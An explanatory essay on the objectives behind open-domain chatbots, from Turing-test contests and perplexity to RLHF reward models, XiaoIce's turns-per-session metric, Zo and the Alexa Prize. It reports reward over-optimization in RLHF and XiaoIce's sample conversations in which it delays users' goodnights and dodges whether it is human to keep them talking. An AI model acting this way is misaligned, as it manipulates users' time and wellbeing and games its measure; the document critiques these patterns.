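# What open-domain chatbots were optimized for, from conversation length to helpfulness ratings

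## Where an objective enters a chatbot

An open-domain chatbot is a program meant to converse on any subject, with no fixed task. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, was an early and very limited ancestor. Later examples include Microsoft's XiaoIce (2014) and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of these programs are social chatbots, which exist for company or entertainment. Others are assistants, which do what the user asks, such as answering questions, writing or coding. Builders of both kinds want the program to converse well, but a computer can only increase something measurable, and nobody can measure conversing well directly. They therefore choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. A system's objective is whatever its builders train, select or tune it to increase, and in practice it is nearly always a proxy.

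### Why open-ended talk has no natural score

A program that books airline tickets is comparatively easy to judge because it either books the correct ticket or doesn't. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), a review of methods for testing such programs, finds that researchers normally score success as yes or no. The review also separates success from perceived success. A passenger can be satisfied with a ticket for the wrong day, but anyone who checks the ticket can catch the mistake.

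Ordinary conversation produces no comparable result to check. If someone writes that their sister has just moved out, a question, a joke and a word of sympathy might all be good replies. That rules out automatic scoring that compares the program's reply with one a person once gave. Researchers borrowed such word-overlap scores from machine translation. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), a team mostly at Amazon, explain that these scores fail because an interesting and valid reply may share hardly any words with the person's reply. They cite earlier work that found weak or no correlation between the scores and human judgement.

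Most researchers evaluate chatbots by asking people to judge them, but the answers are noisy. When Amazon collected ratings from one to five stars for a set of competing chatbots, the standard deviation was 1.5; it would have been 2 if half the users had given one star and half five. One user might give five stars for humor to a chatbot that another finds ignorant. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, add that researchers have not settled on common methods or labels for these judgements, so results from different groups are hard to compare.

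Designers don't agree on whether a long conversation is a good sign. Shum, He and Li (2018), all at Microsoft, point out in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* that designers of task systems want to finish the job and end the conversation as quickly as possible, while a social chatbot brings up new topics to keep it going. They measured XiaoIce's success by conversation-turns per session (CPS), so twenty turns would be a good result for XiaoIce but a poor one for a ticket-booking system.

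### The older aim: passing for human

For decades, the best-known goal for a conversational program was to pass the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot do so reliably. The test seems like a natural way to score open-ended conversation because the messages can cover any subject and the judge reaches a verdict at the end.

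When the objective is to be judged human, people can build programs that meet it without conversing well. ELIZA matched patterns and turned users' own words into questions, yet many users believed they were talking to a person. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY played a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists reading transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. Paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so the program's failures made it more convincing. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which could run on a typewriter connected to nothing.

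The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test competition that awarded money to the most human-like program. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in 1991, where Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, served as a referee. Each entrant chose a single topic, and the rules required the ten judges to talk naturally and forbade "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", which is a style rather than a topic, so his program's non sequiturs could pass as whimsy. Five of the ten judges took the program for a human, and it won. Weintraub also won three of the next four contests. Three judges took a human expert on Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved the prize for finding the loophole, and concluded that the contest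 rewarded tricks such as dodging questions and inserting fake typing errors.

Venkatesh and colleagues rejected the Turing test as a measure for chatbots on similar grounds. If only plausibility counts, a builder does best with safe replies that contain little information, and can avoid the harder task of making them interesting. The judge also has to focus on identifying the machine, when it would be more useful to assess whether the conversation was good. They also argued that a program with vast knowledge has no reason to answer as a person would, and may still be enjoyable to talk to.

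Language models have since passed, and how they did it supports these objections. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 five-minute games in which a judge talked to a person and a machine side by side. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. The persona doubled the score without changing the model's abilities. A version of ELIZA won 23% of its games, and the far more capable GPT-4o, without a persona, won 21%. Judges were also more often right when their reason was that one of the two didn't know something, so a knowledgeable program has to feign ignorance to win. A builder who wanted a useful or interesting chatbot would learn very little from these percentages.

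### Three places where an objective acts

In ELIZA and in most of its early successors, an aim such as seeming human could only work through the programmer, who wrote the rules by hand. Later chatbots learn from data, and this gives an objective three places to act:

- The **training loss** is a number that the training procedure makes smaller by adjusting the model's internal weights.
- The **selection rule** applies after training. The system drafts several replies to a message, scores them, and sends the one with the best score.
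- The **product measure** is what the company looks at when it decides which version of the chatbot to keep and which to drop.

An objective can enter a chatbot through training, through the selection of replies, or through the choice of which version to keep, and people say "optimized for" about all three. If a company says its chatbot is optimized for engagement, engineers may have trained the model on a record of whether users replied. Or they may have trained it on ordinary text and added a separate program that picks the draft most likely to get a reply. Or managers may only have tracked minutes of use per day and kept the versions that increased them. These are quite different systems, and one chatbot can have a different objective in each place.

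### The training loss: predicting the next word

The usual starting point is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that actually came next in a large body of text. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole passage, and perplexity turns that into a score per word. For a text of N words w1 to wN, the recipe is to take the Nth root of the probability and invert it:

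perplexity = P(w1, w2, ..., wN)^(−1/N)

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), describes a very simple model that predicts each word from only the word before it, built from questions that people put to a restaurant-information program. For "I want English food", the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011 and 0.5, and gives a probability of 0.68 that the sentence ends there. The product of all five is about 0.000031. The perplexity is the inverse of the product's fifth root, about 8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log(probability) per word, which is the loss that training reduces, so lowering the loss also lowers the perplexity.

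Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no human judges, only text that the model did not see in training. But Jurafsky and Martin warn that the only way to know whether a better language model helps an application is to use it there and measure the results. For speech recognition, that means counting errors in the transcripts, but open-ended chat has no comparable score. Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts what people wrote, including whatever was dull, rude or false.

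### Selection rules and product measures

The simplest selection rule is best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies, scores each, and sends the one with the highest score. As Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots, this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so builders can replace the rule without retraining the model. However, generating N replies to send one takes more compute, and the rule can't select a good reply that the model never drafted.

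The A/B test is the standard tool for product measures. It gives random groups of users different versions and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the versions and not from the kind of people who chose them. Amazon did something close to this when it connected each user who asked to chat to a randomly selected competing chatbot, without naming it. Companies can compare session length, ratings, or retention (the share of new users who still use the product after a given number of days). An A/B test is good evidence about whatever the company recorded during the test, but it doesn't measure effects that appear later or outside the app. It also compares whole versions, so it doesn't show which replies made the difference.

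### Learning a score from comparisons

None of this captures the judgement that one reply is better than another. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where neither is the correct one but a reader can still say which is better. So builders show people two replies to the same message, record which one they prefer, and use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how a person would judge or react to a reply.

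The reward model gives each reply a single number r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(preferred beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimizes, over all the recorded comparisons,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

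If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the model gives an 88% chance to the choice the person made, and the loss is about 0.13. If the two replies score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the rejected reply scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. Adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. The reward model can rank two bad replies correctly without any indication that both are bad.

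A reward model can be used to select among drafts, as in best-of-N, or to train the language model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, builders first train a language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores each one, and the builders adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. They usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model they started with. The people making the comparisons thus define the objective, and Lambert notes that the method depends on the assumption that paid labelers in a controlled setting want what users will want.

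### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure that tracks something good tends to stop tracking it once people optimize hard for the measure. The Loebner Prize is an example. Seeming human may have correlated with conversing well until people started building programs to win the prize.

In RLHF, Lambert describes a typical curve in which the reward keeps climbing through training, while the real quality of the replies rises for a while, peaks, and then falls. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model scores higher on new messages too, but higher scores no longer mean better replies. It may learn to write long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or to repeat rare words that the reward model happens to overrate. Proxies are still useful, since the early part of the curve is a real improvement.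 The outcome depends on how strongly the builders optimize for the proxy and on the method they use, since reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. Product measures can fail in the same way. A team that tries a hundred changes and keeps those that lengthen sessions will probably keep some that do so by annoying or confusing people.

### An invented example

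Suppose a student writes at one in the morning that they can't sleep and have an exam at nine, and the system has three draft replies. All the numbers below are made up. SSA, the sensibleness and specificity average, comes from judges who mark whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to what the user said.

| Draft reply | Perplexity (lower is better) | Further turns from the user | SSA | Helpfulness reward |
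| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I don't know." | 4 | 0 | 30% | −1.5 |
| "Oh no! Which exam is it, and what worries you most about it?" | 9 | 6 | 90% | 0.5 |
| "Put your notes away and breathe slowly for a few minutes. Resting helps even if you don't fall asleep. Good night, and good luck." | 14 | 1 | 90% | 2.0 |

"I don't know" scores highest on likelihood because people write it after all sorts of messages and each word is easy to predict. The question scores highest on turns gained by a wide margin, while the advice does poorly because its purpose is to end the conversation. SSA ranks "I don't know" last and gives the other two the same score, since they are equally sensible and specific. The advice scores highest on helpfulness, and its lead of 1.5 over the question means that about 82% of judges would prefer it. The other judges might reasonably think that a worried student wants to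 talk first, and a different group of judges could reverse the order.

Suppose the company trains its model only on likelihood, selects replies by predicted turns, and reports retention to its investors. "I don't know" is the model's most likely reply, but the company's system sends the question because it has the most predicted turns, and the student stays up for another six turns. Retention depends on whether the student opens the app again next week, which none of the four columns predicts.

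## XiaoIce: turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a social chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. By July 2018 it ran on more than 40 platforms, including the Chinese apps WeChat, QQ and Weibo, and had sister versions in Japan, the United States, India and Indonesia. Its team wanted users to form a long-term emotional connection with the chatbot, and treated long conversations as the main sign of one. Four members of the team explain how they built it in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). Few companies have described a social chatbot in such detail, but nearly all the figures come from Microsoft's own logs and tests, so outsiders can't easily check them.

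### Two measures of success

The main measure was conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in a session. In the conversations Zhou and colleagues print, a turn is one user message plus XiaoIce's reply. The team optimized for expected CPS, which they estimated by averaging over the conversations of millions of users, usually over one to six months. They also tracked the number of active users, meaning subscribed users, so the count may include people who had stopped talking to XiaoIce.

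Shum and colleagues expected a CPS of one from a search engine, one to three from a personal assistant, three to seven from a system for a task such as travel planning, and ten or more from a social chatbot.

Bland but interactive replies, such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", can raise CPS in the current conversation, since many users will try again. Zhou and colleagues accept this but argue that few people will return to a chatbot that always talks this way, so over several months both CPS and the number of users will fall. They expect skills that complete a task, such as reporting the weather, to lower CPS at first because quick answers shorten sessions. In the long run, they expect users to come to trust the chatbot and talk to it more.

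The long averaging period protects less than this suggests. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot has 100 users who each start one session a day. Half chat for 5 turns and half for 25, so CPS is 15. If a change drives away everyone who chats for 5 turns, CPS rises to 25. Averaging over six months doesn't correct this, because people who have left have no sessions to average. The loss would show up only in the number of active users, and only if the team stopped counting subscribers who no longer chatted.

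Session length is also an odd measure of long-term engagement. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) points out that builders of information systems usually treat turns per session as the short-term signal and sessions per user as the long-term one. The XiaoIce team could evidently count sessions per user, since they follow one man through 71 sessions in about two months, but they don't report the average across users. The companion app Chai later measured retention in its tests instead.

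### How the measure reached the replies

Zhou and colleagues treat conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choice. At each turn the chatbot observes the state of the conversation, takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the user's response, and arrives at a new state. XiaoIce first picks a skill, such as general chat, music or ticket booking, which then picks the reply. The best policy is the one with the highest expected CPS, so a reply that earns no immediate reward can still be the best choice if it leads to more conversation later.

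The team never solved this problem as a whole. The system chose skills using triggers, some learned and others as simple as keywords, and the team wrote the rules inside most skills by hand. They conclude that the framing was a useful guide but has yet to be proved effective as a single method for building the system. They had no model of what makes a conversation rewarding to the user, which they would have needed to train all the parts together by reinforcement learning.

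CPS therefore served mostly as a product measure. The team measured expected CPS and the number of active users in A/B tests of new components. CPS was not the training loss or the selection rule.

For ordinary chat, XiaoIce first gathers candidate replies from three places:

- It retrieves up to 400 from a database of messages and the replies they received. The team filled this from social networks and forums, then added XiaoIce's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. About 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.
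- A neural network writes up to 20 new replies. Its training loss was the usual one, predicting the next word of the replies in the database.
- It retrieves up to 400 sentences from public lectures and news articles, which cover subjects that people rarely chat about.

A ranker then scores every candidate based on how well it fits the last message and the rest of the conversation, and whether it suits XiaoIce's persona and the user's mood. The system picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. This resembles best-of-N sampling, except that the system doesn't always choose the top candidate.

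### The stomach-ache example

The team trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues in which people had labelled replies 0, 1 or 2. One of the published examples is a user who writes "I have a pain in my stomach":

| Candidate reply | Label | What the label means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Exercise is good for your health." | 0 | Lacks empathy or relevance; likely to end the conversation |
| "Have you been drinking hot water?" | 1 | Acceptable; likely to keep the conversation going |
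| "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself." | 2 | Empathetic and in character; likely to drive the conversation |

Hot water is a common home remedy in China, so the question about it at least concerns the stomach. The top-labeled reply offers more conversation as the remedy. Neither reply asks how bad the pain is or how long it has lasted, which a worried friend would probably ask first.

Each label combines several judgements into one number. A reply gets a 2 if it is empathetic, suits the persona, delights the user and is likely to drive the conversation, so the ranker cannot learn that a kind reply might also be short. The labels also record someone's guess about what a user would do next rather than what any user did.

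Most of the other published examples are less worrying. When a user says "I feel so stupid", the reply that lots of smart people say this about themselves gets the top label, ahead of advice to study more. For a failed exam, the top reply is a joke that at least the user no longer has to wonder about passing, which some people would find funny and others hurtful. In these cases, the top labels go to wit and reassurance over advice, and not simply to requests to keep talking.

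Of the components the team describes, image commenting came closest to being trained on engagement. The team had 28 million images with six comments each, and computed the ratings for good comments from how often users in XiaoIce's logs had followed up on them. In an A/B test, the feature doubled expected conversation-turns per session (CPS) in conversations that contained images.

### Changing the subject

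The topic manager decides at each turn whether XiaoIce should change the subject. It checks for signs that the conversation is failing, such as the user starting to reply with "OK", "I see" or "go on", or a draft reply that merely repeats what the user said. If it switches, it ranks possible topics by relevance, freshness, popularity, the user's interests, and how often other users have accepted them. In a month-long A/B test, adding the topic manager raised the expected CPS of ordinary chat by 0.5.

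If no candidate reply is good enough, XiaoIce sends one that an editor wrote in advance. The team avoided "I don't know" because it tends to end a conversation, and preferred lines such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?" Such a line looks a lot like the bland but interactive replies that the team said would drive users away. The topic manager reduces this problem somewhat, because it treats a canned reply as another sign that the subject should change.

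The team also tested the mix of candidate replies. Three judges rated replies on the same 0 to 2 scale. Adding the neural network to the database of past conversations raised the average rating from 0.87 to 1.09 and cut the share of replies likely to end the conversation from 35% to 23%. An A/B test that added both the neural network and the sentences from lectures and news then raised CPS by 0.5 in two weeks. This agreement is some evidence that the judges' ratings track what real users respond to. But the argument against gaming depends on periods of one to six months, and bland questions might also do well in a two-week test.

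The team hardly used CPS to judge individual skills. They had released 230 skills, nearly one a week, and thought no single skill would change CPS noticeably. Instead, they tracked how many people used each skill and how often, and could withdraw a skill that did badly.

### Twenty-three turns

Zhou and colleagues report both measures for six generations of XiaoIce:

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Active users |
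| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

The largest rise in CPS came with the third generation, when XiaoIce gained images and voice and also launched in Japan. Each generation changed several features at once, and often the countries and platforms too, so the table doesn't show which change lengthened the conversations. From 2016 CPS stayed at 23 while the number of users more than quadrupled. The team thinks CPS held steady because better handling of emotion offset new skills that are meant to be quick, such as controlling household devices. The mix of users may also have changed as XiaoIce spread, and an average across all users can't separate these explanations.

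XiaoIce's empathy module tracks the user's mood and opinions and sets the tone of the reply. When the team tested it on Weibo, they found no significant change in conversation turns per session, but active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The team kept the module and called it the most important feature of the sixth generation.

The growth on Weibo is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only compares counts before and after, and a promotion on Weibo could have caused the same rise. It does show that the team was willing to go by user numbers when CPS didn't change, so "optimized for CPS" is only roughly true of XiaoIce.

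"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" compares XiaoIce's 23 turns with an average of 9 for conversations between people, taken from its own user study, and describes XiaoIce's score as substantially better. But people often stop talking because they have said what they wanted to say or have something else to do, and a nine-turn conversation with a friend may be worth more than a longer one with XiaoIce. Long sessions also don't require very good replies. In Google's later tests of its chatbot Meena, judges gave XiaoIce a low sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

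### Prolonged goodnights

Several of the sample conversations continue after the user tries to leave. In one, a man nervous about a singing competition grows bored when XiaoIce brings up its favorite singer, and says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead and says it will see the singer in its dreams. He asks about this, XiaoIce offers him a song, and they talk for nine more turns. Zhou and colleagues give this as an example of the topic manager working well, because XiaoIce changed the subject when the user was about to end the conversation. XiaoIce had just recommended sleep, though, and the man liked the song.

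In another conversation, a woman exhausted from waiting for a late train says good night in her first message. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. A few turns later she insists that this time she means it, and XiaoIce replies that it is almost time to say good morning. When she suggests again that it may be time for bed, XiaoIce asks her a question. The conversation runs to more than thirty turns and turns to her love life. In the team's reading, XiaoIce comforted her after a breakup and helped her regain her confidence. Shum and colleagues describe what appears to be the same conversation, a 31-minute exchange after midnight, as a demonstration of empathy.

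Both readings may be right, since she may have been glad of the company and also slept less. The turn count doesn't measure how she felt the next morning.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often XiaoIce delayed a goodnight. The habit may also have come from the data, since XiaoIce reuses replies from human conversations, and friends and couples tease each other this way. But none of the team's labels obviously fits a reply that ends a conversation well, and the team's product measure went up whenever a user stayed. Researchers later studied farewells in companion apps systematically.

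Shum and colleagues give a daytime example of the same behavior. A user asks XiaoIce for the time. The chatbot has the answer but delays it, which would be a fault in an assistant. It first makes conversation to learn more about the user and lead to a more interesting subject. It gives the time at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

### The 29-hour conversation and the safeguards

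The longest conversation in the logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and contained 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Zhou and colleagues say they checked with the user that this was a person and not another program. The records for Japan and the United States were about 17 and 24 hours, respectively. Such a long session raises CPS considerably, since it adds as many turns to the total as 311 average sessions. Shum and colleagues had cited these records and the high average as proof of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives.

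Zhou and colleagues set a 30-minute timeout on each XiaoIce session to force users to take short breaks for their health. They don't say when they introduced the timeout, how they reconcile it with sessions that lasted for hours, or how many users started again after the break. They also say that if someone starts a long conversation at two in the morning, XiaoIce can suggest going to bed and continuing the next day.

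They also warn that XiaoIce's personality is more perfect than any real person's, so users may form unrealistic expectations and become addicted after chatting for a very long time. They ask whether users who are likely to harm themselves by cutting off everyone except XiaoIce should stay in control. They answer that users should be in control unless the system detects a risk of harm to them or to others. They believe XiaoIce should help people connect with one another and can never replace a human companion.

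The harms these warnings describe would count as success under CPS. Someone who gives up an evening with friends to talk to XiaoIce adds turns to the total. The team reports no measurement of sleep, loneliness or dependence to weigh against those turns, so the safeguards had to work against the main measure with no other measure to show their benefits.

The team's rule on honesty was also difficult to keep. The team writes that it should never confuse users about whether they are talking to a machine. In the first session printed in the paper, a user asks whether XiaoIce is human, and it answers that the user will find out by chatting more. XiaoIce doesn't deny being an AI when the user asks again, but its first answer used the user's uncertainty as a reason to keep chatting when it should have cleared it up.

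### What reporters heard from users

In a news report, Chen (2021) interviewed Melissa, a 26-year-old human resources manager in Beijing who had created a virtual boyfriend with XiaoIce after a painful breakup. She said it relieved a lot of pressure, and that therapy was expensive and not always effective. The report also described Laura, a 20-year-old student who had fallen in love with her virtual boyfriend and was struggling to break the attachment. She needed months to accept that no real person was writing to her. XiaoIce's chief executive Li Di, a co-author of both Microsoft papers, said users commonly suspected that a real person was writing the replies.

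By then the product also rewarded users directly for talking more. They collected points by interacting, which unlocked new features such as virtual holidays with their partner, and fans exchanged tips on reaching the highest level of "intimacy". Li told Chen that the busiest hours were from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m., and that XiaoIce was always better than lying awake staring at the ceiling. This is plausible for someone who can't sleep, but much less clear for someone who could have slept, as in the conversation about the late train.

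Sixth Tone's *The AI Girlfriend Seducing China's Lonely Men*, an article from around the end of 2020, describes a 22-year-old man who had been close to suicide and says XiaoIce saved his life. After he wrote to it, it replied that it would always be there for him. Another user began talking to XiaoIce at 16. When he didn't write as usual one day, it sent him a message saying it was worried and asking him to get in touch. Such a message might touch a lonely teenager, but it is also a standard way to bring a user back to an app.

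Li told the magazine that 75% of XiaoIce's Chinese users were male and that most came from small towns and villages. He saw the virtual partners as temporary support for people looking for a human partner, though several of those interviewed wanted XiaoIce itself as their partner. Chen Jing, who studies digital culture at Nanjing University, warned that the chatbot could addict vulnerable people and leave them open to exploitation.

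The interviews show that a high turn count can come from a user in crisis who finds some comfort, or from one who wants to stop and can't. Both count as success under CPS. There are too few interviews to show how common any of this was.

### Zo: long sessions and return visits

From 2016 to 2019, Microsoft ran Zo, an English-language chatbot built on XiaoIce's technology and given the persona of a 21-year-old woman. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) analyze the complete logs of 2,000 of Zo's roughly one million users. They drew 500 people from each of four messaging platforms and made sure the sample covered a range of behavior. They counted a session as over when the user had been silent for more than 30 minutes. At least three judges then read each user's history and decided what they mainly wanted from Zo.

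They measure short-term engagement by exchanges per session, which corresponds to CPS, and long-term engagement by the total number of sessions. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions came back less often, while the 10% with the most sessions had shorter ones. If the same was true of XiaoIce, selecting for long sessions could have meant selecting against return visits.

Brinkman and Grudin say that this correlation can't settle whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations. They attribute it to Zo remembering almost nothing between sessions, so people who had confided in it for an hour found the next day that it had forgotten them. Part of the pattern may be statistical. One very long session greatly raises the average of someone who visits twice but hardly affects the average of someone who visits fifty times, so the longest averages will tend to belong to people with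 few visits.

Sorting users by what they wanted gives a more complicated picture:

| What the user mainly wanted | Share of interested users | Sessions per user | Exchanges per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendship | 5.1% | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| A virtual girlfriend | 2.1% | 10.2 | 40.4 |
| Conversation for its own sake | 31.2% | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| To provoke offensive replies (trolling) | 16.1% | 4.7 | 18.9 |
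| Games and other skills | 11.9% | 3.3 | 7.5 |

People who wanted a friend or a girlfriend had long sessions and also came back, so long sessions and return visits don't always conflict. Trolls had slightly longer sessions than people who simply wanted to talk. Some users did little but swear at Zo, and many of them continued for longer than average whether or not it replied. A team that looked only at CPS would count all of this as engagement.

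People who came mainly for skills were among the least engaged, which seems to conflict with the XiaoIce team's argument that useful skills build loyalty. Brinkman and Grudin found that other users were often annoyed when they set off a skill by accident. But people who didn't care much for Zo may have preferred its games, and the XiaoIce team's claim was about what skills do for users who also come to talk. Neither group ran the experiment that would settle this. It would give skills to a random half of new users and count how many in each half were still using the chatbot some months later.

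Microsoft released Tay, its first English-language attempt, in 2016 and withdrew it after sixteen hours because a coordinated group of trolls had got it to produce racist and sexually explicit comments. Tay repeated and elaborated on what people said to it, and its defenses against deliberate abuse were weak. Its measure of success had little to do with the failure. Zo also aimed for engagement, but with constant monitoring and far more filters it withstood a six-day attack by more than 900 trolls.

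### XiaoIce after Microsoft

XiaoIce's flirting and frankness kept users talking but caused trouble with Chinese regulators. According to Sixth Tone, QQ removed the chatbot in 2017, though it later returned, and WeChat removed it in 2019. One user had reported that XiaoIce kept sending pictures of scantily dressed women, and it had told another that its Chinese dream was to move to the United States. The developers built a very large filter to keep it away from sex and politics, which Li admitted made it "dumber". Many long-term fans felt betrayed and complained that the company had used their conversations to improve XiaoIce and win business contracts, then taken away the companion they knew.

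Microsoft turned XiaoIce into an independent company in July 2020, and investors soon valued it at more than $1 billion, but it largely missed the rise of large language models. Li gives his side of the story in 凤凰网's *独家对话“小冰之父”* (2026), an interview on the Chinese news site Phoenix. He says that the company's controlling shareholder stopped his team from training such models in China in 2023, and that he lost a struggle for control and had to leave the following year. He has since founded Nextie, whose first product began testing in September 2026. Meanwhile, China has restricted the kind of service that XiaoIce pioneered. Fortune (2026) reports that rules against emotional manipulation by AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026, and that several large technology companies closed their companion services to comply.

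Li now considers daily active users a worthless measure of AI products because it ignores the cost of the computing those users consume. He would compare that cost with revenue instead. He also thinks that building a virtual boyfriend just to keep people company is too small an ambition, and that emotional intelligence should be part of everything an AI does.

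## The Alexa Prize: twenty minutes and a star rating

Microsoft's XiaoIce team mostly counted turns, while Amazon asked university teams for long conversations that people also liked. Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition, in September 2016. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as a chatbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The chatbots ran on Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, so students could test their work on the public. Amazon called them socialbots and wanted them to discuss popular topics such as sports, politics and entertainment.

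### How Amazon scored a conversation

Alexa users in the United States could say "Alexa, let's chat", and Amazon connected them to a random, unnamed chatbot from the competition. They could stop at any time. Alexa then asked them to rate from one to five stars how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again".

Amazon assigned users to chatbots at random, but at first it sent more of them to the chatbots with higher ratings, so that fewer people got a bad one (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018, *Conversational AI*). It switched to equal shares for the semifinals. In 2017 user ratings alone decided two of the three finalists. Amazon chose the third using conversation statistics, a review of the teams' technical papers, and the judgments of more than a thousand employees.

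In the finals, one person talked to the chatbot while three judges listened. The conversation ended when two of the judges wanted it to stop, and each judge then gave a rating.

Asking users whether they would speak to the chatbot again is closer to measuring retention than asking whether the conversation was fun. But users couldn't choose which chatbot they got next time, so it was hard to check their answers against what they later did.

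### What the stars were worth

The average rating rose from 2.76 to 3.16 before the 2017 finals. The public's expectations may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that the chatbots improved by that much. In 2018 Amazon made a better comparison by sending a few users to the previous year's winner, with updated content. All three new finalists scored higher, the best by just over 5%.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average of 200 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.2 stars. To distinguish a 0.1-star difference from chance, a team would need roughly 1,700 ratings for each version of its chatbot. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, enough to rank the chatbots, but a student team testing a change for a week usually had far too few.

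The ratings also depended on who gave them and what they were asked. Venkatesh and colleagues report an average of 3.0 from all users and 2.8 from people who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice. Amazon asked more than 2,000 recruited evaluators specifically about engagement, and their ratings averaged 2.4. The evaluators ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93. The stars were a reasonable way to rank chatbots, but the threshold of 4 was rather arbitrary, since a different question could move every chatbot's rating by half a star.

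*Athena 2.0* (Juraska, Bowden and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of users gave a rating. It also reports that people often started a chat by accident and left after one or two turns, and that some of them rated it anyway. The Montreal team that entered MILABOT in 2017 suspected that users who left no score were mostly disappointed or had wanted something else, such as a game, which would mean the published averages are too high.

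Outsiders could not easily tell from a conversation how the user had rated it. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, asked annotators to estimate how satisfied the user had been in 929 rated conversations. Their estimates correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.22. The annotators may have missed what mattered to the users, or the ratings may have depended on things like mood that aren't evident from a recording.

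### Amazon's composite score

Amazon wanted a more detailed measure than stars, so Venkatesh and colleagues combined several. The correlations below compare the chatbots' averages with their average user ratings:

| Part | What Amazon measured | Correlation with user ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User experience | Ratings from frequent users | 0.93 |
| Engagement | Evaluators' ratings | 0.93 |
| Engagement | Median duration | 0.81 |
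| Coherence | Share of replies that annotators marked as wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Depth | Average number of turns in a row on one subject area | 0.73 |
| Domain coverage | How evenly conversations were spread over subject areas | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Breadth | Number of different topic keywords | 0.07 (not significant) |

Venkatesh and colleagues tried several ways of combining these measures into one score. In one, a chatbot got a point for each measure on which it came within the margin of error of the two chatbots users rated highest. This score had a correlation of 0.66 with user ratings, which they considered strong enough for the score to replace the ratings.

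That is a generous reading, because the share of bad replies alone tracked the ratings better than the whole composite did. Breadth and coverage hardly tracked the ratings, which weakened the composite. Amazon might still want to reward breadth for its own sake, but then the composite would reflect what Amazon values and couldn't substitute for users' opinions. The composite also included user ratings, so some of the 0.66 correlation comes from the ratings correlating with themselves. The comparison covered only about fifteen chatbots.

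The results were much weaker for single conversations. Amazon trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the user's rating of each one from its words, duration and number of turns. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.352 with the real ratings, so they accounted for about 12% of the variation. Fang (2019) points out in *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* that the higher figures come from comparing whole chatbots. Averaging over thousands of conversations cancels out the effects of moods, expectations and misheard words, which dominate any single rating.

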